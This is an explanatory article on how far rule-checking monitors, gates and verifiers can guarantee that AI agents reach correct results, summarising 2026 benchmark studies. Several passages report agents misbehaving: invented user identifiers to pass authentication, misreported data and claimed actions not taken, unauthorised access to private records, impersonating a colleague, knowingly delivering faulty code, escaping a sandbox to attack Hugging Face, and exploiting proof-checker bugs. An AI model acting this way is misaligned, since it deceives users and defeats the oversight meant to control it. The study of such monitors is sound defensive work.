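Some policies can't be fully verified. For example, if an agent must write software that never crashes on any input, no sound verifier can certify every program that meets this requirement. That limit goes back to work by Gödel and Turing in the 1930s and does not depend on how complex a single decision is. Certificates can't get around it, because a fixed checker would still have to accept a valid certificate for every such program. A better argument for certificates is that checking an answer often takes much less computation than finding it.

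### Evidence in place of proof

Most tasks people give to software agents have no formal specification, so an agent cannot formally prove that it has done them correctly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser kind of certificate. Language models in six roles break the agent's work into claims, decide what to check, criticise the list of checks, propose procedures, run them and review the evidence. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict, so no language model can award a pass by itself.

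Two rules make the system harder to fool. The model that derives the final requirements receives the task but not the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot quietly substitute an easier goal. At least one check must also examine the files or programs the agent delivered, and if the only evidence for the final result is the agent's own record, the verdict is "unverified".

Sun and colleagues tested the system on *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a set of 89 command-line tasks with five recorded runs each. In 36 of the tasks, some runs had succeeded and others had failed, and the system had to pick a successful one. It did so in 30, compared with 24 for a method that used the same language model to score the written record of each run. They also let an agent use the system while it worked:

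| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the verifier | Solved with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FrontierMath* (difficult mathematics) | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| *Terminal-Bench 2.1* | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| *CyberGym* (finding inputs that crash vulnerable software) | 50 | 37 | 45 |

The agent took about ten times as long with the verifier, and Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per condition. The comparison therefore does not show whether the agent could have used the extra time just as well without a verifier.

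The verifier also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. An agent had written a fast program for a standard matrix calculation and received full marks. The verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found a two-by-two matrix for which the program's answer violated the equation given in the task. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test did not check the answers. The agent's own testing had revealed a similar failure, but the agent delivered the program anyway.

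This counterexample effectively proves that the program is wrong, since anyone can run it on that matrix and see it fail. A "verified" verdict is weaker evidence, because it means only that the program passed checks that language models devised and reviewed, and those models may have overlooked a requirement. In two of the six tasks where the system chose badly, it had verified a failed run because its checks relied on files the agent had left behind. In another two, it had rejected the only successful run because it interpreted a sentence in the task too literally. In the remaining two, it could not run the decisive checks. Sun and colleagues state that the system is "not an end-to-end proof system".

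### Which decisions are easy to check?

A plan is usually easier to check than to make. A planner may have to search through millions of combinations to find a way to deliver thirty parcels with two vans by noon. A checker only has to simulate the finished plan and confirm that the parcels fit into the vans and the last one arrives on time.

For a route, the checker confirms that the roads connect and adds up their lengths. Showing that no shorter route exists is harder, but the planner can provide a certificate that lets the checker do it. The planner labels every junction with a number, starting with 0 at the start of the route, and the checker confirms that no road raises the label by more than the road's length. Any route to the destination must then be at least as long as the destination's label, so if the proposed route is exactly that long, no route is shorter. Similarly, Schäffeler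 and Abdulaziz's verified final round can confirm that a policy is nearly optimal even if unverified software did the rest of the calculation.

A diagnosis is harder to check. A checker can confirm that the blood test exists, that the doctor or program quoted it correctly and that a guideline supports the conclusion. But the records may not show whether the patient has the disease, and sometimes only the course of the illness will.

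Some judgements have no agreed standard to check them against. Suppose a customer asks the shop to accept a return one day after the deadline because of a death in the family. The agent can document its reasons for making an exception and a checker can confirm the dates, but no formula defines when an exception is fair. The shop could write a rule, such as allowing an extra week after a bereavement. The agent's decision would then be easy to check, because a person at the shop would already have decided what is fair.

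## Whether a path rule can guarantee the right result

Once the shop has decided what counts as a fair refund, a monitor can enforce a path rule that blocks every unfair one. But an agent that never refunds anybody would also follow this rule, so the rule doesn't guarantee that customers get the refunds they are owed.

### The agent that does nothing

A rule of the form "never do X" forbids certain steps, so an agent that takes no steps cannot break it. An agent that is allowed to do nothing can therefore follow every such rule and still fail any task that requires something to change, so compliance does not guarantee success.

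The argument also applies to an agent that starts well and then stops, because if a complete path breaks no "never" rule, stopping partway along it breaks none either.

Some tasks require no changes, for example because the agent should refuse the request. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the official scorer of *τ-bench* accepts an empty path in 5 of the 115 retail tasks. In the other 110, an agent that does nothing fails even though it breaks no "never" rule.

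Deadlines seem to be an exception. "Never let seven days pass without a refund" is a safety property, and an agent that does nothing breaks it. So a safety property can logically imply a good result, but the difficulty with deadlines is enforcing them.

### Why more rules do not help

Alpern and Schneider's theorem identifies what the "never" rules lack. It states that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L, and the proof shows how to find them:

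1. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P. A path is in S if, at every moment, it could still continue in a way that satisfies P.
2. Let L contain all paths except those that are in S but not in P. Then a path is in both S and L exactly when it is in P.
3. L is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in L. If the beginning can still continue into P, that continuation is also in L. If it can't, all its continuations lie outside S, and L contains everything outside S.

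Suppose P is "the agent follows the four rules and closes the case with exactly $48 refunded". S requires that this always remain possible, and L requires that it happen. An agent that refunds $36 violates S immediately, because the limit of one refund prevents it from sending the other $12. An agent that keeps asking the customer for details can satisfy S forever without closing the case.

Adding more "never" rules does not supply the liveness property L. The intersection of safety properties is itself a safety property, so a rulebook of any length amounts to one safety property. Alpern and Schneider also point out that the only property that is both safety and liveness is the one that every path satisfies. In practice, a rulebook of this kind can therefore guarantee that something eventually happens only by setting a deadline.

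### Monitors that can only stop a run

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it watches each step and ends the run when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor works under three restrictions:

- It sees only one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. Whether a secret influences an output, for example, depends on what the output would have been in other runs.
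- It doesn't know what will happen next, and the run may stop at any moment. It therefore can't let an unacceptable beginning through in the hope that the agent will put things right later.
- If it rejects a run, it must do so after finitely many steps.

Schneider proved that every policy that fits these restrictions is a safety property. In one of the paper's examples, a customer has just paid a seller. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but no monitor of this kind can prevent the seller from stopping work and keeping the money.

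Such a monitor also can't enforce some safety properties, including most deadlines, because ending a run does not stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. A monitor can enforce "after a failure, nobody logs in for three time units" by blocking logins, but it can't enforce "every request leads to a delivery within three time units", because it can't block the clock tick that causes the violation. Similarly, if the agent does nothing within the shop's seven-day limit, the monitor can only record that the deadline has passed.

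### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can stop a run, suppress single actions or insert actions of their own. They required a good monitor to be sound (its output always obeys the policy) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy). Without transparency, they note, a monitor could enforce any policy by letting nothing through.

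*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), by the same researchers, shows what these powers add. An edit automaton, a monitor that can suppress and insert actions, reports to the program that an action has gone through but holds it back until the sequence is valid. If the shop requires a receipt for every refund, the monitor can hold the refund until the agent has written the receipt, then release both. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

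This technique lets a monitor enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An endless path satisfies such a property exactly when the path so far is valid at infinitely many moments. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit".

The technique has two main limits. First, a monitor can't hold back an email if the agent needs the reply to continue. Second, the agent's duties can overlap. For example, an agent might have to eventually close every file it opens, but always open the next file before closing the last one. It may eventually close each file, but there is never a moment when all of them are closed, so the monitor never reaches a valid point to release what it is holding.

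Even where holding back actions works, it does not make the agent finish the job. If the agent never writes the receipt, the monitor never releases the refund. Ligatti and colleagues also have to assume that the empty path is valid, because otherwise the monitor would have no valid output when the program does nothing.

### When actions cannot be undone

Agents that pay people and send emails often can't delay their actions, because each step depends on the result of the last. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves a theorem about monitors for such agents, which Ray calls gates. A gate allows, blocks or replaces each proposed action before it takes effect. It decides based on the actions that have already taken effect, the proposed action and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts from outside.

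- A gate is *sound* if the actions it lets through obey the policy, whatever the agent proposes.
- A gate is *transparent* if it never blocks or changes any action in a path that obeys the policy.

The theorem says that a gate can be both exactly when the policy is a safety property and a program can determine, for any finite path, whether the path has already broken it. (The policy must also permit at least one path.)

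One direction of the proof constructs the gate. Before each action, the gate checks whether the path would still obey the policy with that action added, and blocks the action if not. The gate is sound because a path can violate a safety property only by taking a specific bad step, and the gate blocks every such step. It is transparent because a path that obeys the policy contains no such step, so the gate blocks nothing on it.

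For the other direction, suppose the policy is not a safety property. Then some path x breaks the policy even though each finite beginning of x could continue into a path that obeys it. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of x one by one. At every step, the gate receives the same input as it would on some obedient path that has matched x so far. Transparency requires the gate to allow the action on the obedient path, so it must also allow it on x. The gate therefore allows all of x and is not sound.

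Ray illustrates this with the policy "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". Here the confirmation comes after the payment, like an entry in the shop's accounts. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate has two options:

| The gate's decision | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Allow the payment | The agent may never confirm it, and nobody can take the payment back, so the gate is not sound |
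| Block the payment | The agent may have been about to confirm it, so the gate has interfered with a path that obeys the policy and is not transparent |

Replacing the payment with a different action also interferes with the obedient path, and substituting an equivalent payment changes nothing. Deciding at random doesn't help either. An edit automaton could enforce this policy by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives, but Ray's gate has to decide immediately.

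Ray's written definition of soundness is weaker than the one above. It rules out only paths that begin in a way no continuation could repair. A gate that allowed the unconfirmed payment would be sound under this definition, because a confirmation could always come later. The second direction of the proof needs the stronger definition, which Ligatti and colleagues use and which Ray assumes when discussing the payment example.

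Ligatti and colleagues proved a forerunner of this result in *Edit Automata*. They showed that a monitor that must let each valid action through before it reads the next can enforce only safety properties on an unconstrained program, even if it can suppress and insert actions. Ray extends this to actions that carry data, such as amounts and recipients, and to rules that depend on outside facts.

The shop can avoid the theorem's limit by changing the policy to require the entry in the accounts before the payment. The new policy is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it. However, the gate will also block some harmless runs in which the agent would have paid first and made the entry a minute later.

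### A rule that contains the answer

These theorems limit what a monitor can do about liveness. But partial correctness, the claim that the result is right if the task ends, is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it if a program can work out what the right result is. The shop could add two rules:

- always (refund of $x → x = 12 × items returned)
- always (close the case → total refunded = 12 × items returned)

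| What the agent tries to do | Original four rules | With the two new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Has the customer confirm $48, refunds $48, closes the case | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has the customer confirm $36, refunds $36 | Allowed | Monitor blocks the refund |
| Refunds $48 without asking | Monitor blocks the refund | Monitor blocks the refund |
| Closes the case without a refund | Allowed | Monitor blocks the closing |
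| Keeps asking for details and never closes the case | Allowed | Allowed |

If the customer has kept all five items, the amount due is zero, and the new rules allow the agent to correctly refuse payment and close the case.

The shop needs both rules. With only the closing rule, an agent that refunded $36 could neither send the other $12 nor close the case, so the case would stay open forever even though the agent had broken no rule. The rule about the amount prevents this by blocking the $36 refund. In the terms of Alpern and Schneider's proof, it keeps the path inside S, where a correct ending is still possible.

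The monitor now blocks every wrong ending, but it still cannot make the agent issue the refund. The rules may even prevent the right ending, since the confirmation rule blocks the correct $48 refund indefinitely if the customer never answers. Schneider observed that ruling out more runs can never violate a safety property, and that the extreme case is a policy that forbids everything. Ruling out more runs can violate a liveness property, however, because each additional rule may block a route to the goal.

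### Making sure that the agent acts

One way to get the missing action is to check the agent's whole plan before it starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write their plan as a short program before they call any tool. Software translates the program into a finite model, and a model checker examines every route through it. If a route breaks a rule, the language model gets a description of that route and tries to repair the plan. The checker can verify "eventually" rules because the finite model includes the steps to come. Schneider's result doesn't apply to this checker because the result covers only monitors with no information beyond the steps taken so far.

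In one experiment, an agent investigates a security alert. One rule requires it to isolate the affected computer, and another requires that every ticket it opens eventually be resolved or passed on. Nikolaou and colleagues took a correct plan and wrote seven faulty versions, including one that never isolates the computer. *CaMeLoT* rejected all seven, while a simplified checker that looks at each call separately rejected one. The researchers chose kinds of faults that a call-by-call checker can't express, so the experiment shows that the methods differ but not how often the difference matters.

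A plan can also satisfy every security rule without doing what the user asked. In a separate test on 97 ordinary tasks, 22 plans passed both *CaMeLoT* and the older system it extends but did not accomplish the task. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore added an optional step in which a language model derives further requirements from the user's request, such as "the agent must eventually call this tool". Checking such a requirement can show that the plan contains the call, but not that the call will succeed.

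Another approach is to let the monitor act by itself. In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2025) work on enforcers that can issue commands at any time, not only in response to something the system does. *In the Nick of Time* describes a mechanism that works out from the policy which action is due and carries it out before the deadline, using the system's existing functions. In the shop, such an enforcer could send the $48 itself if the case were still open on the sixth day.

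This works only if the policy sets a deadline, because a requirement to pay "eventually" doesn't specify when the enforcer must step in. The enforcer also needs access to the payment service. Ligatti and colleagues mention that a monitor may be unable to insert an action because it lacks the necessary passwords or keys. An enforcer that can pay refunds is in effect a second agent, though it may be simple enough to verify with the methods for proving total correctness.

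### When a path rule secures the outcome

A path rule guarantees the right result under these conditions:

- Before an action takes effect, a program can compute whether a correct ending would still be possible afterwards and, if the action ends the task, whether the result is correct.
- The facts that this computation needs are available at that moment, and they are true.
- Something other than the rule ensures that the agent goes on to finish the task.

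If the first two conditions hold, a monitor can prevent the task from ending with a wrong result. If the task is also certain to end, the system is totally correct.

The computation is a multiplication for a refund and the RSS formula for a following distance. Some goals have no such computation. Suppose the shop wants its agent to choose a replacement the customer will like. No program can check this before the parcel arrives, so a rule can only require something related, such as the same size and colour.

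Even when a rule is easy to compute, the facts it relies on may be wrong or unavailable. If a warehouse worker has scanned a parcel twice, the rule about the amount requires the agent to pay $48 when the shop owes $36. Other facts are not in any database. To enforce "never email private information to strangers", a monitor has to determine whether a text contains private information, usually with a language model as the judge. Ray tested such judges with a small language model as the agent. The stricter of two judges reduced the share of runs in which an attack succeeded from 4.7% to 0.4%. But it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task success fell from 25% to 18%.

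Ray also tried to calibrate 23 judges to miss at most 5% of violations. The procedure set every one to block everything, which satisfies the guarantee just as the agent that does nothing satisfies the shop's rules. The test contained only 35 violations, too few to support a 5% guarantee for any judge that lets something through.

For a refund, a timer may be enough to make sure that somebody finishes the task. If the case is still open after five days, the timer passes it to a human colleague, who can phone the customer and send the $48.

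## How compliance and correct results relate in tests

An agent that is free to do nothing can obey every "never" rule and still fail, so compliance does not imply success. In practice, though, agents that keep the rules might almost always reach the right result. If so, the shop could treat a record with no violations as good evidence that customers get their money. To find out, researchers have to score each run for both compliance and the result.

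### LeanGuard: agents that keep the rules and fail

Sankar and colleagues built LeanGuard, a monitor for tool-using agents. They took the written policies that *τ²-bench* gives its customer-service agents and formalised the parts that a check on tool calls can enforce. This produced 17 rules for retail and 14 each for airlines and telecoms. A language model drafted the rules in Lean, and people corrected them.

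Each rule is a permit (p), a requirement (r) or a prohibition (f). LeanGuard decides on a proposed call with the formula

allow ⇔ (p₁ or p₂ or …) and (r₁ and r₂ and …) and (not f₁ and not f₂ and …) and no errors

For a refund, a permit might allow the agent to use the refund tool, while the requirements are that the customer owns the order and has confirmed this exact refund. Without the "no errors" condition, a missing record could make "no refund so far" evaluate to true.

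As long as LeanGuard's records are accurate and every consequential call passes through it, its theorem guarantees that the agent cannot make a change the rules forbid. The theorem does not cover whether the agent achieves the customer's goal. LeanGuard also does not use the benchmark's reference answers, so the test measures compliance and results separately.

Sankar and colleagues tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks (114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom). Each model attempted each task once under each of three conditions, for 1,390 runs per condition.

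| Condition | Forbidden calls that took effect | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | At least 33 | 72.7% |
| LeanGuard reports only that it did not execute the call | 0 | 68.9% |
| LeanGuard also names the broken rule and gives a hint | 0 | 70.9% |

The zeros follow from LeanGuard's design. The success rates are more informative, because nearly a third of the runs with LeanGuard failed even though the agent broke none of the formal rules. Without a guard, about 380 runs failed, but forbidden calls took effect in only 28, so even a perfect guard could have prevented only a small share of the failures. The true number of runs with forbidden calls may be higher, because nobody could check afterwards whether the customers had consented.

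The drop in success is statistically significant with bare denials but not with feedback. The drop comes from the retail tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% with feedback, while success on airline and telecom tasks rose by two to three percentage points. One retail rule was stricter than the benchmark's own policy and blocked 158 calls, which may account for part of the loss. For the largest model, feedback seemed to do worse than bare denials. But the agent with feedback never received a denial in 35 of the 43 tasks that only the bare-denial version solved, so chance also plays a role.

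Some of the failures may come from errors in the benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a *τ²-bench* run in which a customer cancelled two flight bookings and asked what the remaining flights cost in total. The agent made the right changes and correctly answered $708. The benchmark scored the run as a failure because its reference answer, $1,628, included bookings the customer had asked to cancel. Errors like this raise the failure rate in all three conditions, so they distort the comparison between conditions less than the failure rates themselves. All five models are also small by late-2026 standards, and the best agents would probably fail less often.

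"Compliance" here covers only the formal rules. Sankar and colleagues used the largest of the five models as a judge to look for breaches of the full written policies. It flagged 9.7% of the runs without a guard and 6.5% of those with LeanGuard and feedback. An audit of the flagged runs with feedback found real gaps in the rules, such as allowing agents to hand customers to a human too early. It also found errors by the judge, which flagged roaming activations because it lacked access to the record showing that the customer was abroad.

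### What agents do after a denial

A blocked agent can still succeed if it finds out what was missing and tries again, but LeanGuard's agents rarely recovered this way. With bare denials, they later met the missing requirement and completed the action in 34 of 620 cases (5%). Feedback raised this to 48 of 526 (9%). Under feedback, 35 of the 47 runs that contained a recovery succeeded (74%), compared with about 35% of the runs in which the agent received a denial and never recovered.

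Lean can also search for a corrected call. After the experiment, Sankar and colleagues replayed 1,613 denials, of which 252 were due to values in the call, such as the wrong payment method. For 88 of these, a search program found a similar call and proved that the rules permit it, typically within 2 milliseconds. Most repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent had later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those runs succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66.

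The proof covers only whether the rules permit the repaired call. Suppose the customer confirms $36, then the agent notices its mistake and tries to refund $48. The shop's rules block this because the customer never confirmed $48. Depending on which edits the shop allows, the search could change the amount back to $36 and prove that the rules permit that refund.

### Permission to read only

Sankar and colleagues also ran their agents on DTap, a test of how well agents resist manipulation. The agents were allowed to read records but not change them. Manipulation through direct instructions succeeded in 57.9% of runs without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. Success on harmless tasks also fell with LeanGuard, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

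Success depended on whether a task required changes. In telecoms, where harmless tasks rarely require them, success stayed at about 75%. In travel, finance and law, it fell to zero. Half of the lost tasks were medical cases in which LeanGuard refused to register the patient. Excluding medical tasks, success on harmless tasks fell from 60.2% to 24.3%. An agent without authority to change anything is close to the agent that does nothing, and Sankar and colleagues accept that the setup overstates the protection a practical policy would give.

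LeanGuard also missed harm that agents caused through what they wrote. In all 289 manipulations that still succeeded, it had allowed no tool call that changed anything, and in 158 it had allowed no tool call at all. The agents had, for example, misstated a bill or a company policy, or asked for personal details under a pretext. In customer-service and travel tasks where the test scored only the agent's text, LeanGuard reduced the success rate of manipulation from 41.0% to 30.2%. The shop's monitor has the same weakness, because it has no tool call to inspect when the agent tells a customer that the shop owes nothing.

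### A guard with its predictions reversed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied guards that use a language model to predict, before each action, whether that action will lead to a violation. If the predicted risk is too high, the guard blocks the action and prompts the agent to revise it.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions matters by reversing them in one condition, so that the guard treated harmless actions as risky and risky ones as harmless. The table shows the results on a set of digital office tasks. Each cell gives the safety score, which falls with each violation, followed by the task completion score. Both run from 0 to 100.

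| Model | No guard | Working guard | Reversed guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 |

All three models scored higher on safety with the reversed guard than with the working one, so anyone who compared only the safety scores would choose the reversed guard. Most of the actions an agent proposes are presumably harmless, so the reversed guard blocked most of the work and left the agent few chances to break a rule.

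The working guard improved safety for these models but used about six times as many tokens as no guard. Zhao and colleagues also tested replacing the predictions with the actual result of trying each action in a copy of the environment, which gave mixed results. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion score from 88.2 to 89.7. Qwen scored somewhat lower on both (84.7 and 78.3), while GLM scored slightly lower on safety (73.8) and slightly higher on completion (78.6). Violations still occurred later in the runs.

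An agent can comply with the rules and still get poor results, even when no guard is in place. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on business software. The model that best avoided forbidden actions did so in 95.2% of the tasks that had such restrictions, but it ranked 14th of 16 overall.

### When blocking a step saves the task

Checks on an agent's actions raise task success when they block a step that would have made the result wrong. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into verified checks on tool calls, and these checks raised success on the airline tasks of *τ²-bench*. An agent that cancels a booking against the rules leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task. Blocking the cancellation gives the agent another chance. In tasks where the checks never intervened, success did not fall.

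In retail, success moved the other way. The retail policy allows one modification per order, so an agent that changes the items first can no longer update the address. This happens with or without the checks. *NOMOS* attributes the retail result to such ordering problems. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also reports a gain in task success from blocking actions that would have corrupted the final state, and the gains with Agent-C fit the same explanation. However, the checks in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) had no significant effect on *τ²-bench*.

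Blocking an action helps only if there is a permitted way to finish the task and the agent finds it. In the simulations of *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a guard reduced violations from 77% to zero, and 80.5% of the runs in which it refused an action still ended in a permitted delivery. Dantas and colleagues describe tests on *τ-bench* in which models instead invented user identifiers to get past authentication, or looked for another unsafe route after a guard had blocked the first.

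### Correct results from runs that broke the rules

*Beyond Task Completion* measures how often agents succeed while breaking the rules. Three models attempted each retail and airline task of *τ-bench* four times. GPT-5 then read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had:

- followed the policy;
- described the policy correctly;
- reported data correctly;
- done what it claimed to have done;
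- respected the customer's wishes;
- answered the customer's questions.

A success counted as clean only if the run passed all six checks.

| Model | Retail: all successes → clean successes | Airline: all successes → clean successes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% → 58% | 60% → 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% → 27% | 48% → 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% → 16% | 40% → 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes were corrupt, depending on the model and the domain. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on task success but fell behind it on clean successes. GPT-5 solved 58% of the retail tasks in all four attempts, but solved only 24% cleanly all four times.

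These figures combine different kinds of faults. In the airline tasks, GPT-5's most common fault was taking actions that broke the policy, and a monitor could often have blocked them. Mistral's most common fault was misreporting data, for example by miscalculating a refund or inventing flight details. A check on tool calls would miss many of these false statements.

A manual review of all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The review covered only runs the judge had flagged, so it does not show how many the judge missed. It also found that some successes were accidental. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, but the benchmark still scored the run as a success.

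*Willful Disobedience* reports an even higher share of violations. Its tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and judge whether a run followed them. Of 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs with a perfect score on *τ²-bench*, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

That percentage is a poor measure of danger. The most common violation by far was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. AgentPex also counts departures from a plan that it predicted itself, and it can penalise one mistake under two headings. But it did find some serious faults, including seven instances in which o4-mini skipped the identity check before changing a customer's account. The three models tested are now old, so these rates may not hold for current agents.

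*Willful Disobedience* also directly measures how well compliance predicts the result. AgentPex scored each run from 0 to 100 on how well the agent followed the rules about its replies. Successful runs averaged 70.2 and failed runs 56.9. If one successful run and one failed run were picked at random, the failed run would have the lower score about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the score were unrelated to the result. Compliance with these rules therefore helps predict the result, but a cut-off of 65 flags only 48% of the failed runs.

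### Tasks with a tempting shortcut

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that exceed their authority without anyone trying to manipulate them. Each of its 648 tasks has a permitted way to finish and a useful but unauthorised shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but it can also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox for more detail.

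The benchmark detects unauthorised steps by comparing the agent's tool calls with a list. A language model then judges whether the agent completed the task. It is given the run without the unauthorised steps, so those steps cannot earn credit. The table shows five of the 13 models.

| Model | Task success | Runs with an unauthorised step | Success without an unauthorised step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
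| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Ministral-3-14B had the highest rate of success without unauthorised steps, although seven other models completed more tasks overall. Llama-4-Maverick took the fewest unauthorised steps but also completed the fewest tasks.

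Models that completed more tasks also tended to overstep their authority more often. Within a single capable model, however, staying within authority was almost unrelated to completing the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92.8% of the runs in which it stayed within its authority and in 92.3% of all its runs.

The unauthorised steps were usually unnecessary. In 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models succeeded without taking any. Getting agents to avoid these steps and still succeed was harder. When Cao and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in a framework that separates planning from execution, the share of runs with an unauthorised step fell from 61% to 8%. But the success rate among runs without one also fell, from 94% to 23%.

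Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt agents, so the rates do not measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. A person who audited 20 of the tasks found that the permitted route was feasible in only 70% of them and that the success criteria were valid in 70%.

### Which controls reach which errors

If most failures don't come from forbidden actions, other controls have to catch them. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. A language model read each run in full, traced the failure to its origin and listed the controls that could have detected the error and acted on it.

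The errors usually began in the first fifth of the run. In 42% of the runs, they began when an agent made a wrong decision despite having enough information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it had never performed.

| Control | Could have reached the error | Was the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence | 74% | 11 runs |
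| Task contract fixed at the start | 67% | 17 runs |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | 43% | 17 runs |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | 40% | 14 runs |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 38% | 20 runs |
| Human review | 33% | 0 runs |
| Run-time policy on actions | 32% | 3 runs |
| Tests | 21% | 8 runs |

The independent judge comes first because the record often contradicted the error before the run failed. This happened in 68 of the 95 runs, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

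Run-time policies do badly in this table partly because of the sample. In 92 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, so a guard against wrong payments would have had nothing to block. Wang and colleagues also list separately some controls that are path rules in the wider sense. For example, "Store no claim without a source" restricts what a step may contain, and a monitor could enforce it if agents had to store claims through a tool. Path rules can therefore address more than 32% of the errors if some of them govern how an agent forms its beliefs.

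The table records judgements about what each control could have done. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with the controls in place, and no human annotator checked the language model's analysis. Some failures did not come from the agents. In one collection of 58 runs, a content filter stopped the model in 26, and in 25 of these the surrounding software then submitted a final answer that no agent had given.

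Wang and colleagues describe another run, from a simulated software company, in which an agent took a forbidden step and also acted on a false belief. The agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A permission rule could have blocked the renaming, but the agent would still have waited for an answer from a person it had never contacted.

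## Whether the specification and the model match the world

The agent that spent 81 turns waiting for Alex Turner acted on a false picture of its surroundings. Engineers can make a similar mistake when they write the specification and the world model for a proof. The proof may then be valid even though the real system fails.

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof of safety makes a deployed system safe:

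- The checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs.
- The mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from its axioms.
- The definitions mean what people think they mean.
- The model fits the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model cannot do.

The proof relies on all four and cannot establish any of them.

### How the conditions can fail

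In 2026, Lean's developers repaired its kernel, the part of the program that checks every proof. Version 4.32.1 fixed a bug that an OpenAI model had helped find. Version 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI reported after AI systems had searched for weaknesses. An OpenAI agent had turned one of these three into two ways of proving a contradiction. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent could use such a bug to "prove" that any monitor is safe. People who write proofs in good faith are unlikely to hit on a bug like this, but an AI system that earns rewards for accepted proofs might look for one. Running the proof through a second, independent checker reduces the risk.

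An inconsistent theory would do just as much damage. In 1902, Bertrand Russell told Gottlob Frege of a contradiction in the system Frege had tried to build arithmetic on. The theories behind today's main theorem provers have no known contradictions, and Kang and Kim show that a theory only has to be consistent for the safety statements it proves to be true. Suppose a theory proves "the monitor never lets an unconfirmed refund through", but the statement is false. Then some finite run contains such a refund, and the theory can also prove that the refund occurs, by a step-by-step calculation of the run. It therefore proves both the statement and its opposite, which a consistent theory cannot do. A consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency, so its consistency has to be assumed, but all proofs in the theory share this one assumption, which mathematicians have studied for a century.

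Wrong definitions are a more practical worry. Agent-C's refund rule checks only whether the payment method's name contains "gift_card", so it would let an agent send money to a card that is not in the customer's account. Agent-C's theorem would still hold in that case.

The deployed program can differ from the program in the proof. Strauss and Mitsch had to assume that the computer's arithmetic is exact, which it often is not. Suppose the shop proves its rule about the refund amount using exact numbers, but the deployed monitor stores prices in binary floating point. A customer returns three stickers at $0.10 each. The monitor adds the prices and gets 0.30000000000000004, which does not equal 0.30, so it blocks the correct refund.

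The surroundings can also differ from the model. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in an isolated test environment where only the registry for downloading software packages had internet access, and that access was limited. In its tests, OpenAI treated the registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. The agents escaped, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment but had not proved it safe. Kang and Kim point out that a proof that modeled the registry the same way would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

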